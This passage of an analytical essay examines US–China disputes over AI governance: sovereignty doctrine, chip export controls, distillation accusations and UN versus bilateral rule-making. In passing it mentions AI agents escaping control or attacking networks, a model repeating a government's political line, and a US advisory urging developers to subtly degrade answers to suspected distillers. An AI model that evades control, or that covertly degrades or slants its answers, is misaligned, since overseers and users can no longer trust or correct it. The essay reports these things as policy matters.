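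| Idea | Internet and data texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers obey local law | Companies follow the law where they operate (2020 data initiative) | Suppliers of AI "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries they supply (2023 initiative) |
| Limits on content | No incitement to subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred (Cybersecurity Law, Article 13) | Nearly the same list, plus a duty to uphold "Core Socialist Values" (2023 measures, Article 4) |
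| Services or content from abroad | Regulators have it blocked (Cybersecurity Law, Article 52) | Regulators have "technical measures" taken (2023 measures, Article 20) |
| Non-interference | No interference in other countries' internal affairs (Xi, 2015) | No use of AI to manipulate opinion or intervene in other countries' affairs, "social systems and social order" (2023 initiative) |
| Equality | Equal part in governing the internet (Xi, 2015) | Equal rights to develop and use AI (2023 initiative) |
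| Data in another country | Foreign states need that country's permission (2020 data initiative) | No equivalent; opposition to illegal collection of personal information (2023 initiative) |

The non-interference clause is broader than a ban on election meddling, since almost any political content could affect "social order". In the internet texts, the clause on local law mostly applied to foreign companies operating in China. Now that Chinese companies export AI, the version in the AI initiative also applies to Chinese developers operating abroad.

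### The argument, and the American objection

The doctrine depends on an argument that Chinese officials rarely set out in full:

1. States are legally equal, so none has authority over another.
2. Networks, data and the people who use them are in the territory of one state or another.
3. Each state has supreme authority over what is in its territory.
4. Foreign rules, services and content therefore need that state's consent to operate there.

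Few governments would dispute the first premise. The second is convincing for cables and data centres but much less so for information. Copies of an open-weight model can be in many countries at once, and when someone in Shanghai uses a chatbot running in Oregon, the exchange takes place in both countries. The third premise leaves open who gives consent. Under the doctrine, the government does, even when the person in Shanghai wants the foreign service. Much of the disagreement with Washington is about whether that person's choice should count.

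American officials object that sovereignty over data gives governments an excuse for censorship. In a cable of 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to oppose data localisation and similar rules. He warned that such laws would disrupt data flows, limit AI and cloud services and extend government control in ways that can "enable censorship". He accused China of bundling infrastructure projects with restrictive data policies to gain influence and access to foreign data, but the law he named as unnecessarily burdensome was European. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that Washington was asking for looser rules overseas while tightening its demands on the same companies at home.

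The other common objection is that the doctrine fragments the internet. Hao explains in the defence journal *PRISM* that the network may split into separate national ones if each state controls its own part.

Xi had answered the censorship charge at Wuzhen by arguing that online freedom needs order. "Freedom is what order is meant for and order is the guarantee for freedom," he said. He was defending restrictions on speech, not denying them. His defence would be more persuasive if the restrictions were narrow, but a ban on damaging the state's honour can cover ordinary criticism. The sovereignty doctrine does not require censorship, since a state could also use its independence to protect free speech. But it removes other governments' standing to complain, which is why human rights complaints against China achieve so little when Beijing treats them as interference.

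The Chinese government has a better answer on fragmentation. In the 2021 paper, it told states to keep the internet interoperable, prevent it from fragmenting, and not break trade rules in the name of sovereignty. Chinese and American computers still use the same basic protocols. But this answer covers only the technical network, and two people with fully compatible equipment can still be unable to reach the same websites or AI services.

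Washington also promotes a form of AI sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an audience in New Delhi in February that AI governance "must be local" and that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He promoted "real AI sovereignty", by which he meant that countries should adopt the best available technology, preferably American, and run it under their own control.

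Kratsios promised that American products could help countries keep sensitive data within their borders, in the same month that Rubio told diplomats to fight laws requiring data to stay there. The two positions are compatible if customers can choose to store data at home without their government ordering it. Beijing would leave that choice to the government. Beijing also wants global rules made through the UN on an equal basis, while the Trump administration doesn't want global rules.

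### A foreign model in China, and a Chinese model abroad

Apple's attempt to bring its AI features to China shows how the doctrine works in practice. Regulators approved Apple Intelligence in July 2026, reportedly with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba as partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). In October they cleared Alibaba's models for use in it (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). The next day, Tim Cook said in Shanghai that Apple had approval (China Daily, 2026, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*). Apple had still not released the service in mainland China, nearly two years after launching it elsewhere.

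The doctrine requires only that Apple obey Chinese law, not that the model be Chinese. In practice, a company that builds a service on someone else's language model must use one that is on file with the Cyberspace Administration, and Table.Media's *Sinolytics Radar* reported in an undated item that no foreign model had registered. If a foreign model could not get approval however well it followed the content rules, sovereignty would be serving as trade protection, which the Chinese government's own 2021 paper rules out.

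The reverse case is a Chinese model that repeats Beijing's political line to users in another country, as DeepSeek's models did in CAISI's 2025 tests. The 2023 measures do not require this abroad, since they cover services for the mainland public. A company that has trained a model to satisfy Chinese regulators probably exports the same model because training another costs money.

The Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI "for the purposes of" manipulating opinion or intervening in another country's affairs, so a breach depends on the developer's purpose. A developer that exports its domestic model to save money has no such purpose, though the effect on a foreign user may be the same. If the host country has no law against the model's answers, the developer has also met its duty to obey local law.

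Yet Beijing's own doctrine would let the host country ban the model. In 2021 the Chinese government wrote that states may stop foreign organisations from spreading distorted facts in their territory when this seriously damages national security or public interests. Beijing could still complain that a ban was an unfair trade barrier, but would find it hard to call the ban a violation of Chinese sovereignty. Kratsios has used the same problem as a sales argument, promising foreign buyers American models "without embedded political orthodoxies".

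Open-weight models complicate both the ban and the duty to obey local law. If a company in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and alters it, that company is arguably the supplier, and it is already subject to Brazilian law. The doctrine works best for a service with an identifiable foreign operator, but Chinese developers often give their models away for others to run.

### Inspection and information sharing

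If the United States wanted to check whether a Chinese laboratory was following an agreed safety rule, its inspectors would need the Chinese government's consent to see training records or an unreleased model. The 2021 paper says that no state may access another's digital infrastructure without permission. The laboratory's own invitation would not be enough, because under the 2020 data initiative foreign governments should not obtain data through companies without the state's consent.

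China's doctrine of sovereignty allows inspection under a treaty, because a state that agrees to admit inspectors is exercising its sovereignty. The doctrine excludes inspection by right, where an outside body can demand entry over a government's refusal. It also excludes hacking into a laboratory to verify compliance, since the Chinese government lists cyber-espionage among the violations of sovereignty. An American administration that rejects global governance of AI would presumably not grant Chinese inspectors a right of entry either, so the doctrine is only one of the obstacles to verification.

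One country can check some of the other's AI models without permission. CAISI could test DeepSeek and Kimi models without visiting China because their developers had published the weights. Such tests can show how a released model behaves, but not what a company is training now or what went wrong during development.

Article 19 of China's 2023 generative AI measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The inspectors must keep state and commercial secrets confidential and may not pass them on unlawfully. A Chinese official who learned of a dangerous fault this way would therefore need legal authority to describe it to American officials, most obviously from a decision higher up in the government.

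The doctrine leaves more room for voluntary sharing between governments. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China calls for exchanges of information and good practice, and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not specify who should review it. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 fits this approach, because each government decides what to report and neither gains access to the other's systems.

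The Chinese government wrote in its 2021 paper that no state should "knowingly allow" anyone to use its territory for digital activities that undermine another state's security. This duty could make the channel more useful. If Washington warned Beijing that agents running on Chinese servers were attacking American networks, Beijing could no longer claim ignorance, and its own doctrine would require it to act. It could still reply that it had investigated and found nothing, and American officials would have no right to examine the servers themselves.

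## Development rights and technology denial

Chinese officials use cyber sovereignty to explain why a state may keep out foreign AI services. When another state withholds technology from China, they invoke development rights, the claim that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. Technology denial means withholding chips, tools or models from another country. Beijing treats it as an injustice, while Washington calls it export control for national security.

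### From equal rights to the agenda

The argument starts with the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which China's foreign ministry wrote that every country should have the same right to build AI and use it, however small or weak it is and whatever its social system. Building advanced AI takes advanced chips, and making those chips takes specialised machines that only a few countries produce. On this view, a government that restricts sales of the chips or the machines denies other countries part of their right. Because these restrictions affect who can build AI, they are also a problem of AI governance, and governments should discuss them in talks on AI.

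Chinese officials seldom put all these steps together, but their writings or statements support each one. In the same initiative, the ministry opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese diplomats complained about US restrictions at Geneva in May 2024, and that September TC260 listed export restrictions among AI safety risks. Xi made the point more mildly at the White House on 24 September 2026, telling Trump that the two AI powers should each use their strengths and not guard against each other.

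### The declaration of 1986

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development on 4 December 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with eight abstentions. China voted for it, and the United States cast the only vote against. Article 1 describes development as an "inalienable human right". Article 3 says states have a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development", and a government could easily argue that a chip ban is such an obstacle.

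American delegates have since objected that human rights belong to individuals and that the phrase "right to development" has no agreed international meaning. But the United States has not opposed the right consistently. After voting against the declaration in 1986, it joined a consensus reaffirming the right at the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. Neither the 1986 declaration nor the Vienna declaration is binding.

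The 1986 declaration supports the Chinese premise only in part. It gives the right to development to "every human person and all peoples", while the foreign ministry gives it to countries. A programmer in Shanghai could therefore invoke the declaration against Chinese internet filtering as well as against American export controls. The declaration also calls for special help for developing countries, which makes it an awkward basis for a complaint by China. After the New York talks, Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and Xi's own remarks at the White House were similar.

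The premise is more convincing when applied to countries that have little AI of their own. China has worked to win their support through capacity-building, which means helping them acquire the skills, data and computing power that AI requires. It sponsored a UN resolution on capacity-building in 2024. Wang Yi presented an action plan in New York that September, and China and Zambia then launched a group of like-minded states at the UN to promote these efforts.

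China decides which countries to train and what to give them, and Zambia has no right to demand Chinese chips or models. Capacity-building is therefore good evidence that Beijing wants AI to spread, but not that it believes one state owes another the means to build AI.

### A right to build and a right to buy

If every country has an equal right to develop AI, its effect on other countries' exports depends on the kind of right it is. A right that only forbids interference would let Washington refuse to sell chips to China, but not sabotage a Chinese chip factory. To claim that Washington must sell the chips, Beijing would need a stronger right that obliges others to supply the means of development, and the 1986 declaration offers only a general duty to cooperate.

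Besides declining to sell technology to China itself, the United States restricts what companies in other countries may sell to China when their products depend on American technology. These restrictions can block sales that both the buyer and the seller want. China therefore has a basis for complaint even if a right to development only protects it from interference and doesn't oblige other countries to supply it. The United States replies that companies that build with American technology accept the conditions that come with it.

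China has a stronger case under trade law, which imposes binding duties. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have generally promised not to ban or restrict exports, and in December 2022 China filed a complaint there against the American chip controls. But the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war, other emergencies in international relations, and trade that supplies a military.

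The United States holds that each WTO member judges for itself whether the national security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and ruled that panels may check whether the required circumstances exist and whether the member is acting in good faith. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning that December because Washington had blocked new judges, so China has little prospect of a final ruling that the United States would have to accept.

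The exception clearly suits controls that keep chips out of weapons programmes. It is harder to apply to controls meant to preserve a lead in AI, unless the lead itself is an essential security interest. Bessent's remark that the biggest AI risk is China getting ahead implies that it is, in which case the exception could cover almost any restriction on a competitor.

### China's own controls

China also restricts exports that other countries need for AI. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced new controls on rare earths, metals used in products such as magnets and chipmaking machines. The ministry defended the controls as a legitimate way to protect national security. They covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese material. Officials were to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

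Beijing suspended these controls within weeks as part of a trade truce. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the suspension was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The two governments have since extended the wider truce to 10 January 2027.

A foreign chipmaker that could not get Chinese metals could make nearly the same complaint as Beijing, including the objection to rules that follow a product across borders. Chinese officials could answer that they were retaliating against American restrictions, and the timing supports this, since Washington had extended its controls to more Chinese companies less than two weeks earlier. But retaliation is a different defence from national security, and by using it they would accept that a government may withhold an input to AI to put pressure on another country.

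China also restricts the means of building AI, so if every such restriction denies a development right, China's do too. Beijing's ministries usually argue more narrowly that export controls are legitimate but the United States abuses them. That position is consistent with China's own conduct, but it leaves open how far controls can go in the name of security before they become abuse, and neither government accepts the other as the judge of that.

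### Why Washington keeps the controls out

American officials have rarely disputed the Chinese premises in public and have instead refused to negotiate over technology controls. Before the Geneva round, a US official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'*. An official also said there would be discussion of "their concerns", so the Chinese delegation could complain about the controls but not bargain over them.

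Trump's administration has kept that position. In New York in September 2026, Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Stanciuc, Beijing had wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue. Five days later, Greer repeated that the talks had not covered the small amount of high-quality American chips that need export licences, according to The Korea Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026) gives the reason as protecting US technological advantages, which is closer to Bessent's worry about falling behind than to concern about weapons.

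There is a reasonable case for excluding export controls from the talks. If the controls protect national security, negotiating over them would invite China to demand chips in return for cooperation against hackers or runaway AI agents, even though China would benefit from that cooperation anyway. Officials who meet to discuss how AI systems fail may also know little about export licences.

The second point carried more weight in 2024. The AI dialogue is now part of the trade consultations, so its negotiators also handle restricted goods. China's main export controls, those on rare earths, were on the agenda in New York, but America's were not. Before the meetings, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he hoped to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems", which many Chinese officials would say the chip controls are causing.

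Washington has not always kept its export controls separate from trade, either. In the truce of November 2025, it suspended for a year the rule that had extended its controls to more Chinese companies, while China suspended its new rare-earth measures. The following month, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more advanced AI chips, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Taking a share of the revenue does not make a sale safer, so Chinese officials can fairly conclude that Washington will relax some controls in return for money or trade concessions. Washington may still have imposed the controls for security reasons, and a government can decide that a particular sale is safe.

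### The November chip rule

Four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese company that cannot import such a chip may be able to rent time on one in a foreign data centre. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was meant to stop companies from using these arrangements to get around existing restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the department, presented the rule as closing a gap in a security measure, a description under which the rule denied China nothing new.

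The department filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres worldwide that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there may pass them on.

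China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law to control conduct in another. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States had overstretched the concept of national security and was suppressing China's high-tech industries, as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry also accused the United States of overstretching national security, and threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

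Both governments therefore used the language of security, the United States to justify the rule and China to threaten a response. The two Chinese ministries treated the rule as a trade offence. Neither called it an AI risk or asked to discuss it in the AI dialogue, although TC260's framework would have supported doing so. Both ministries also complained that the rule departed from what the two sides or their leaders had agreed, but neither named a promise that it broke. Since Greer had publicly excluded chips from the September talks, they were probably appealing to the general commitment to stable relations.

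The rule gives China's argument more force than a simple refusal to sell would, because Washington now restricts a data centre in Malaysia that may be willing to serve a Chinese customer. The licence requirement for the five countries also exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, so an American company in Malaysia may be able to receive chips for which a Malaysian company needs a licence. This makes access to the means of building AI unequal, even though the American explanation, that a local company is more likely to divert the chips to China, may be correct. Most of the countries affected are developing ones that Beijing has been trying to persuade.

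The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the bureau said in its press release that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent can ask He Lifeng to discuss the dangers of AI separately from the chip controls, but Chinese officials know that the Treasury helped write those controls.

The presidents did not let the rule disrupt their meeting. US officials had said beforehand that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

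### Distillation

In the dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, Washington is the side complaining of a loss. In one Chinese project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found the practice in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

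In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accepts that distillation is "legitimate and useful" in research. The agencies objected to the companies' methods, accusing them of using a grey market of intermediaries to get around American companies' regional restrictions, breaking the terms of use, and extracting capabilities that the developers wanted to keep to themselves. They added that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

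In their detailed account, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of 2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September of that year. This error makes the agencies' list of models less reliable as evidence against a particular company, but it does not refute the wider accusation, which the Chinese researchers' own papers partly support.

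In the advisory's summary, the agencies called the campaigns "malicious" and a breach of terms, which is a weaker charge than the "theft" alleged by other officials. Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over "IP theft" in July, according to *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026). A breach of terms is easier to establish, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, and a customer who does this without permission breaks a contract. To show theft, Washington would have to explain what the companies stole when they paid for the answers, especially as US copyright does not protect text written by a machine without a human author. The charge would be stronger if the companies used stolen accounts or disguised their identities.

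China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation as groundless and called distillation a "neutral technical means" that companies use worldwide (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). In July the commerce ministry had already called threats of sanctions "AI hegemony" (People's Daily, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

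The commerce ministry also accused Washington of double standards. It had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to distillation itself, but a weaker reply to the advisory, because it matters whether a model's developer permits distillation. DeepSeek, for example, expressly allows others to distil its R1 model, while Anthropic does not allow competitors to distil Claude.

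The ministry's September statement comes closest to applying the whole development-rights argument to a current dispute. The ministry accused the United States of trying to preserve a "computing power monopoly" and prevent other countries from sharing in the achievements of AI. It said China was willing to hold constructive discussions in the AI dialogue on the basis of equality, but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. On this view, American companies' restrictions on their models are another form of technology denial. The US agencies gave Beijing some support for this view by advising American developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the answers would be less useful for training.

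US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of it could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters, as AsiaOne reported. They made no concrete commitments. This is one side's anonymous account, and the offer depends on a definition of theft that the two governments do not share. They might agree that using a stolen account is theft, but the Chinese definition would not cover millions of paid questions to an American chatbot.

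## Who should make the rules

The United States and China have not agreed on a body to decide when an export control becomes abuse or when distillation becomes theft, and they disagree about whether one should exist. Chinese officials want the UN to set international rules on AI, while the Trump administration wants each country to make its own rules.

### Three models

China and many developing countries favour UN-centred governance, which means making rules for AI through UN bodies in which every state has a seat. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI governance must rest on the legitimacy of the UN system, according to the UN's transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

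In a coalition of like-minded states, governments that share values or interests agree on principles among themselves and may invite others later. The G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have produced AI principles this way. European governments, Japan and the Biden administration worked through such groups.

Under the third model, each country regulates its own companies and makes bilateral deals where it needs them. The Trump administration prefers this model, though it is still somewhat interested in coalitions. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports Washington's argument that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. It also mentions work with like-minded nations as the alternative to the UN.

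| Model | Who has a say | Example | China's position | Trump administration's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-centred governance | All 193 UN members | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Favours it | Rejects it |
| Coalition of like-minded states | States that the members admit | G7 | Objects to "ideological lines", but has joined when invited | Works with allies, mainly on exports |
| National rules and bilateral deals | Each government, plus any partner it chooses | US–China incident channel | Accepts it alongside the UN | Favours it |

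Governments mix these models in practice. Under Biden, the United States belonged to the G7's AI process, opened the Geneva talks with China and, according to a United Nations transcript, convened the Security Council in December 2024 to discuss AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 at a summit to which Britain invited only about thirty governments.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

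The UN now has two standing arrangements for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Their annual report can inform policy but cannot prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither can make binding rules, and the General Assembly kept military AI outside their scope.

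The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 through a resolution adopted by consensus, so neither the United States nor China cast a recorded vote. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, welcomed the two bodies at the Security Council the following month. Kratsios spoke directly after him and rejected global governance of AI altogether, although the United States had let the resolution pass a few weeks before.

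In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 experts. China and many American allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part. National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, listed the four themes as opportunities and effects, capacity-building, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. The panel presented its first report, which had taken the experts three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The article names no American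 official among the speakers, though a Chinese state agency had little reason to quote one.

Access to AI came up repeatedly in Geneva. EJIL: Talk! judged it the one theme that could produce real commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development. Countries disagreed about whether AI rules should rest on human rights, and they said very little about where governments should deal with AI as a danger to peace or security. The session therefore went further on China's preferred subject, the right to develop, than on the misuse and runaway agents that Bessent wants to discuss. An American official could reasonably conclude that the Dialogue is the wrong place to raise those risks, but the United States voted against the panel and has done little to make the Dialogue more suitable.

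### China's case for the UN

Ma told the Security Council that the UN should play a "central role" and that AI rules should rest on broad consensus. The reasoning is that AI will affect people in every country, including countries that build none of it, so every country should have a say in the rules, and only the UN includes them all.

For its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Of the UN's 193 members, 118, mostly developing countries, belonged to none of the seven. Only the members of the G7 belonged to all of them.

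The advisory body's count of 118 countries left out regional efforts, so it overstates how far these countries are from any rule-making. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, who also asked the UN to lead, told the Security Council about an AI strategy that African states had adopted together in 2024. China is not one of the 118, because as a G20 member it had accepted that group's AI principles, one of the seven initiatives in the sample. Beijing's complaint about exclusion is therefore mainly on behalf of other countries.

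UN membership gives a country no power over AI laboratories in California. If the United States stays out, a UN rule on frontier AI would not cover most of the leading developers. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on how to handle an AI disaster.

China's best reply is that countries without AI laboratories still buy AI systems, host data centres and suffer cyberattacks, so they need to be able to judge what they import. Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that developing countries lack the capacity to assess models, audit their security and set standards, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The UN could help them build that capacity even if Washington never took part. That would be useful, but it would be much less than a central role in governing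 AI.

### The American case against it

Kratsios gave the fullest American statement at the same Security Council debate. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said. He argued that overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He preferred to rely on citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations.

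He also dismissed "so-called existential risk", the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival, as an ideological fixation. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, connects the two points by arguing that an administration that doubts such risks sees less need for global rules. That part of the argument became less convincing a year later, when Bessent was asking China to discuss AI agents that escape control. His request suggests that the administration now takes some large risks more seriously, though it has not changed its mind about who should deal with them.

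American officials also object that international bodies are slow. Kratsios contrasted progress with "bureaucratic management" in 2025, and in New Delhi in February he warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The UN's record supports this objection. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to set up the panel and the Dialogue, but the panel presented its first report almost 22 months later, and Anthropic released Mythos in the meantime.

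Bilateral talks have not been faster, though. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva round of 2024 and the next official session on AI, in New York. A yearly UN meeting at least takes place on schedule, while bilateral talks can move quickly when both presidents want them to, as they did in September 2026, and can stop completely when the presidents don't.

The objection about innovation is weak when applied to the existing UN bodies, because a panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy cannot delay an American model. Kratsios could answer that voluntary standards tend to become binding, because governments copy them into their own laws and purchasing rules. This does happen, but through national decisions, which he says he wants to protect.

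The fear of capture by rivals deserves more weight. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, and China is active among the developing countries that make up the majority. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. At Geneva, Song said that China was systematically building AI capacity through the UN and empowering developing countries. He sits on the panel in a personal capacity, so praising his own government's programme is the kind of statement that worries American officials.

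However, Song is one of 40 members, and the limit of two per nationality makes it hard for any government to control the panel. The February 2026 vote is also hard to attribute to Chinese influence, since so many of Washington's allies were on the winning side. Staying away gives China more room to influence the panel, so American officials who fear it will adopt Chinese positions have a reason to take part and argue against them.

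Trump repeated the rejection before the leaders of the APEC economies in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). IANS, relying on White House press pool reports, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) and Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) both give "globalist" instead of "robust".

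Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. Opposition to "robust" regulation would extend to strict American laws, while "globalist" regulation means rules made internationally. "Globalist" is more likely, because two agencies reported it and it matches what Kratsios had been saying for more than a year. In both versions, Trump added that the United States would not allow anything that would control or stifle the technology.

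Trump and Xi discussed AI on the same day. China's foreign ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on superintelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is consistent with his rejection of global AI rules, because under the third model a president can refuse rules from an international body and still make a deal with one other country.

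### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China defends the UN's central role, but it has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva session ended. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories and mentions no Western country.

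Xinhua calls the signatories founding members but gives no date on which the agreement takes effect. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, and states usually have to ratify a treaty after signing it. So far, WAICO has a headquarters city, a founding text and 29 signatures, but it has yet to show what it will do.

The agreement promises to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter but describes WAICO as independent, so WAICO is not a UN body. Its founders make up less than a sixth of the UN's membership. For now it looks more like a coalition than UN-centred governance, even though Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South (developing countries).

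UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports WAICO. He attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say. WAICO would need several times as many members to meet that standard.

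### Two charges of self-interest

Critics of China say it prefers the UN because it has influence there. WAICO partly supports their claim, since Beijing proposed the organisation, signed up many friendly governments and put the headquarters in Shanghai. But other states also judge a forum by who sits in it. At the Security Council debate in 2025, Russia's delegate questioned whether AI belonged on the agenda and complained that Western states were overrepresented on the Council. Ma, whose country has a veto there, called the Council's role "indispensable", although it has only 15 members, so most of the 118 would have no seat.

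Even if China's argument is self-interested, those 118 countries were outside the seven initiatives. A better test of Beijing's sincerity would be whether it accepted a UN rule that restricted China itself, such as outside inspection of its laboratories. Its sovereignty doctrine would let it refuse, and nothing the panel or the Dialogue has produced so far constrains a Chinese developer, so China has supported the UN's role in AI while giving up very little.

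The corresponding charge against the United States is that it resists only the rules it does not write. CSIS notes that Trump's July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims for worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. Standards that everyone uses work much like rules. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, told ministers in South Korea that the United States wanted to be the "global partner of choice". At the Security Council he spoke of making American AI a global gold standard.

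American officials can answer that customers are free to turn down American products, and that the administration dislikes heavy regulation at home as well as abroad. This is a good answer for models, but it fails for chips, because the November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centres in Malaysia even though Malaysia had no vote on it. Since so much of the world's AI depends on American technology, the United States is exercising much of the centralised control that Kratsios rejects when it comes from an international body.

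### The same dispute in the bilateral talks

A deal between two countries does not have to mention the UN, but disagreement over the UN's role still affects the talks because the governments differ about what such a deal is for. In its readout of the May 2024 Geneva round, China called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and presented its work with the United States as part of a wider international effort to form a global framework. In its own readout, the United States spoke of building global consensus on safe and trustworthy AI and did not mention the UN.

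Trump's officials have dropped even the goal of a global consensus. Bessent's aim of avoiding misunderstandings concerns only the two countries. Xi has continued to argue for broader international cooperation. In Shanghai in July, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he asked Trump to coordinate with China on AI's security risks, as EconoTimes reported.

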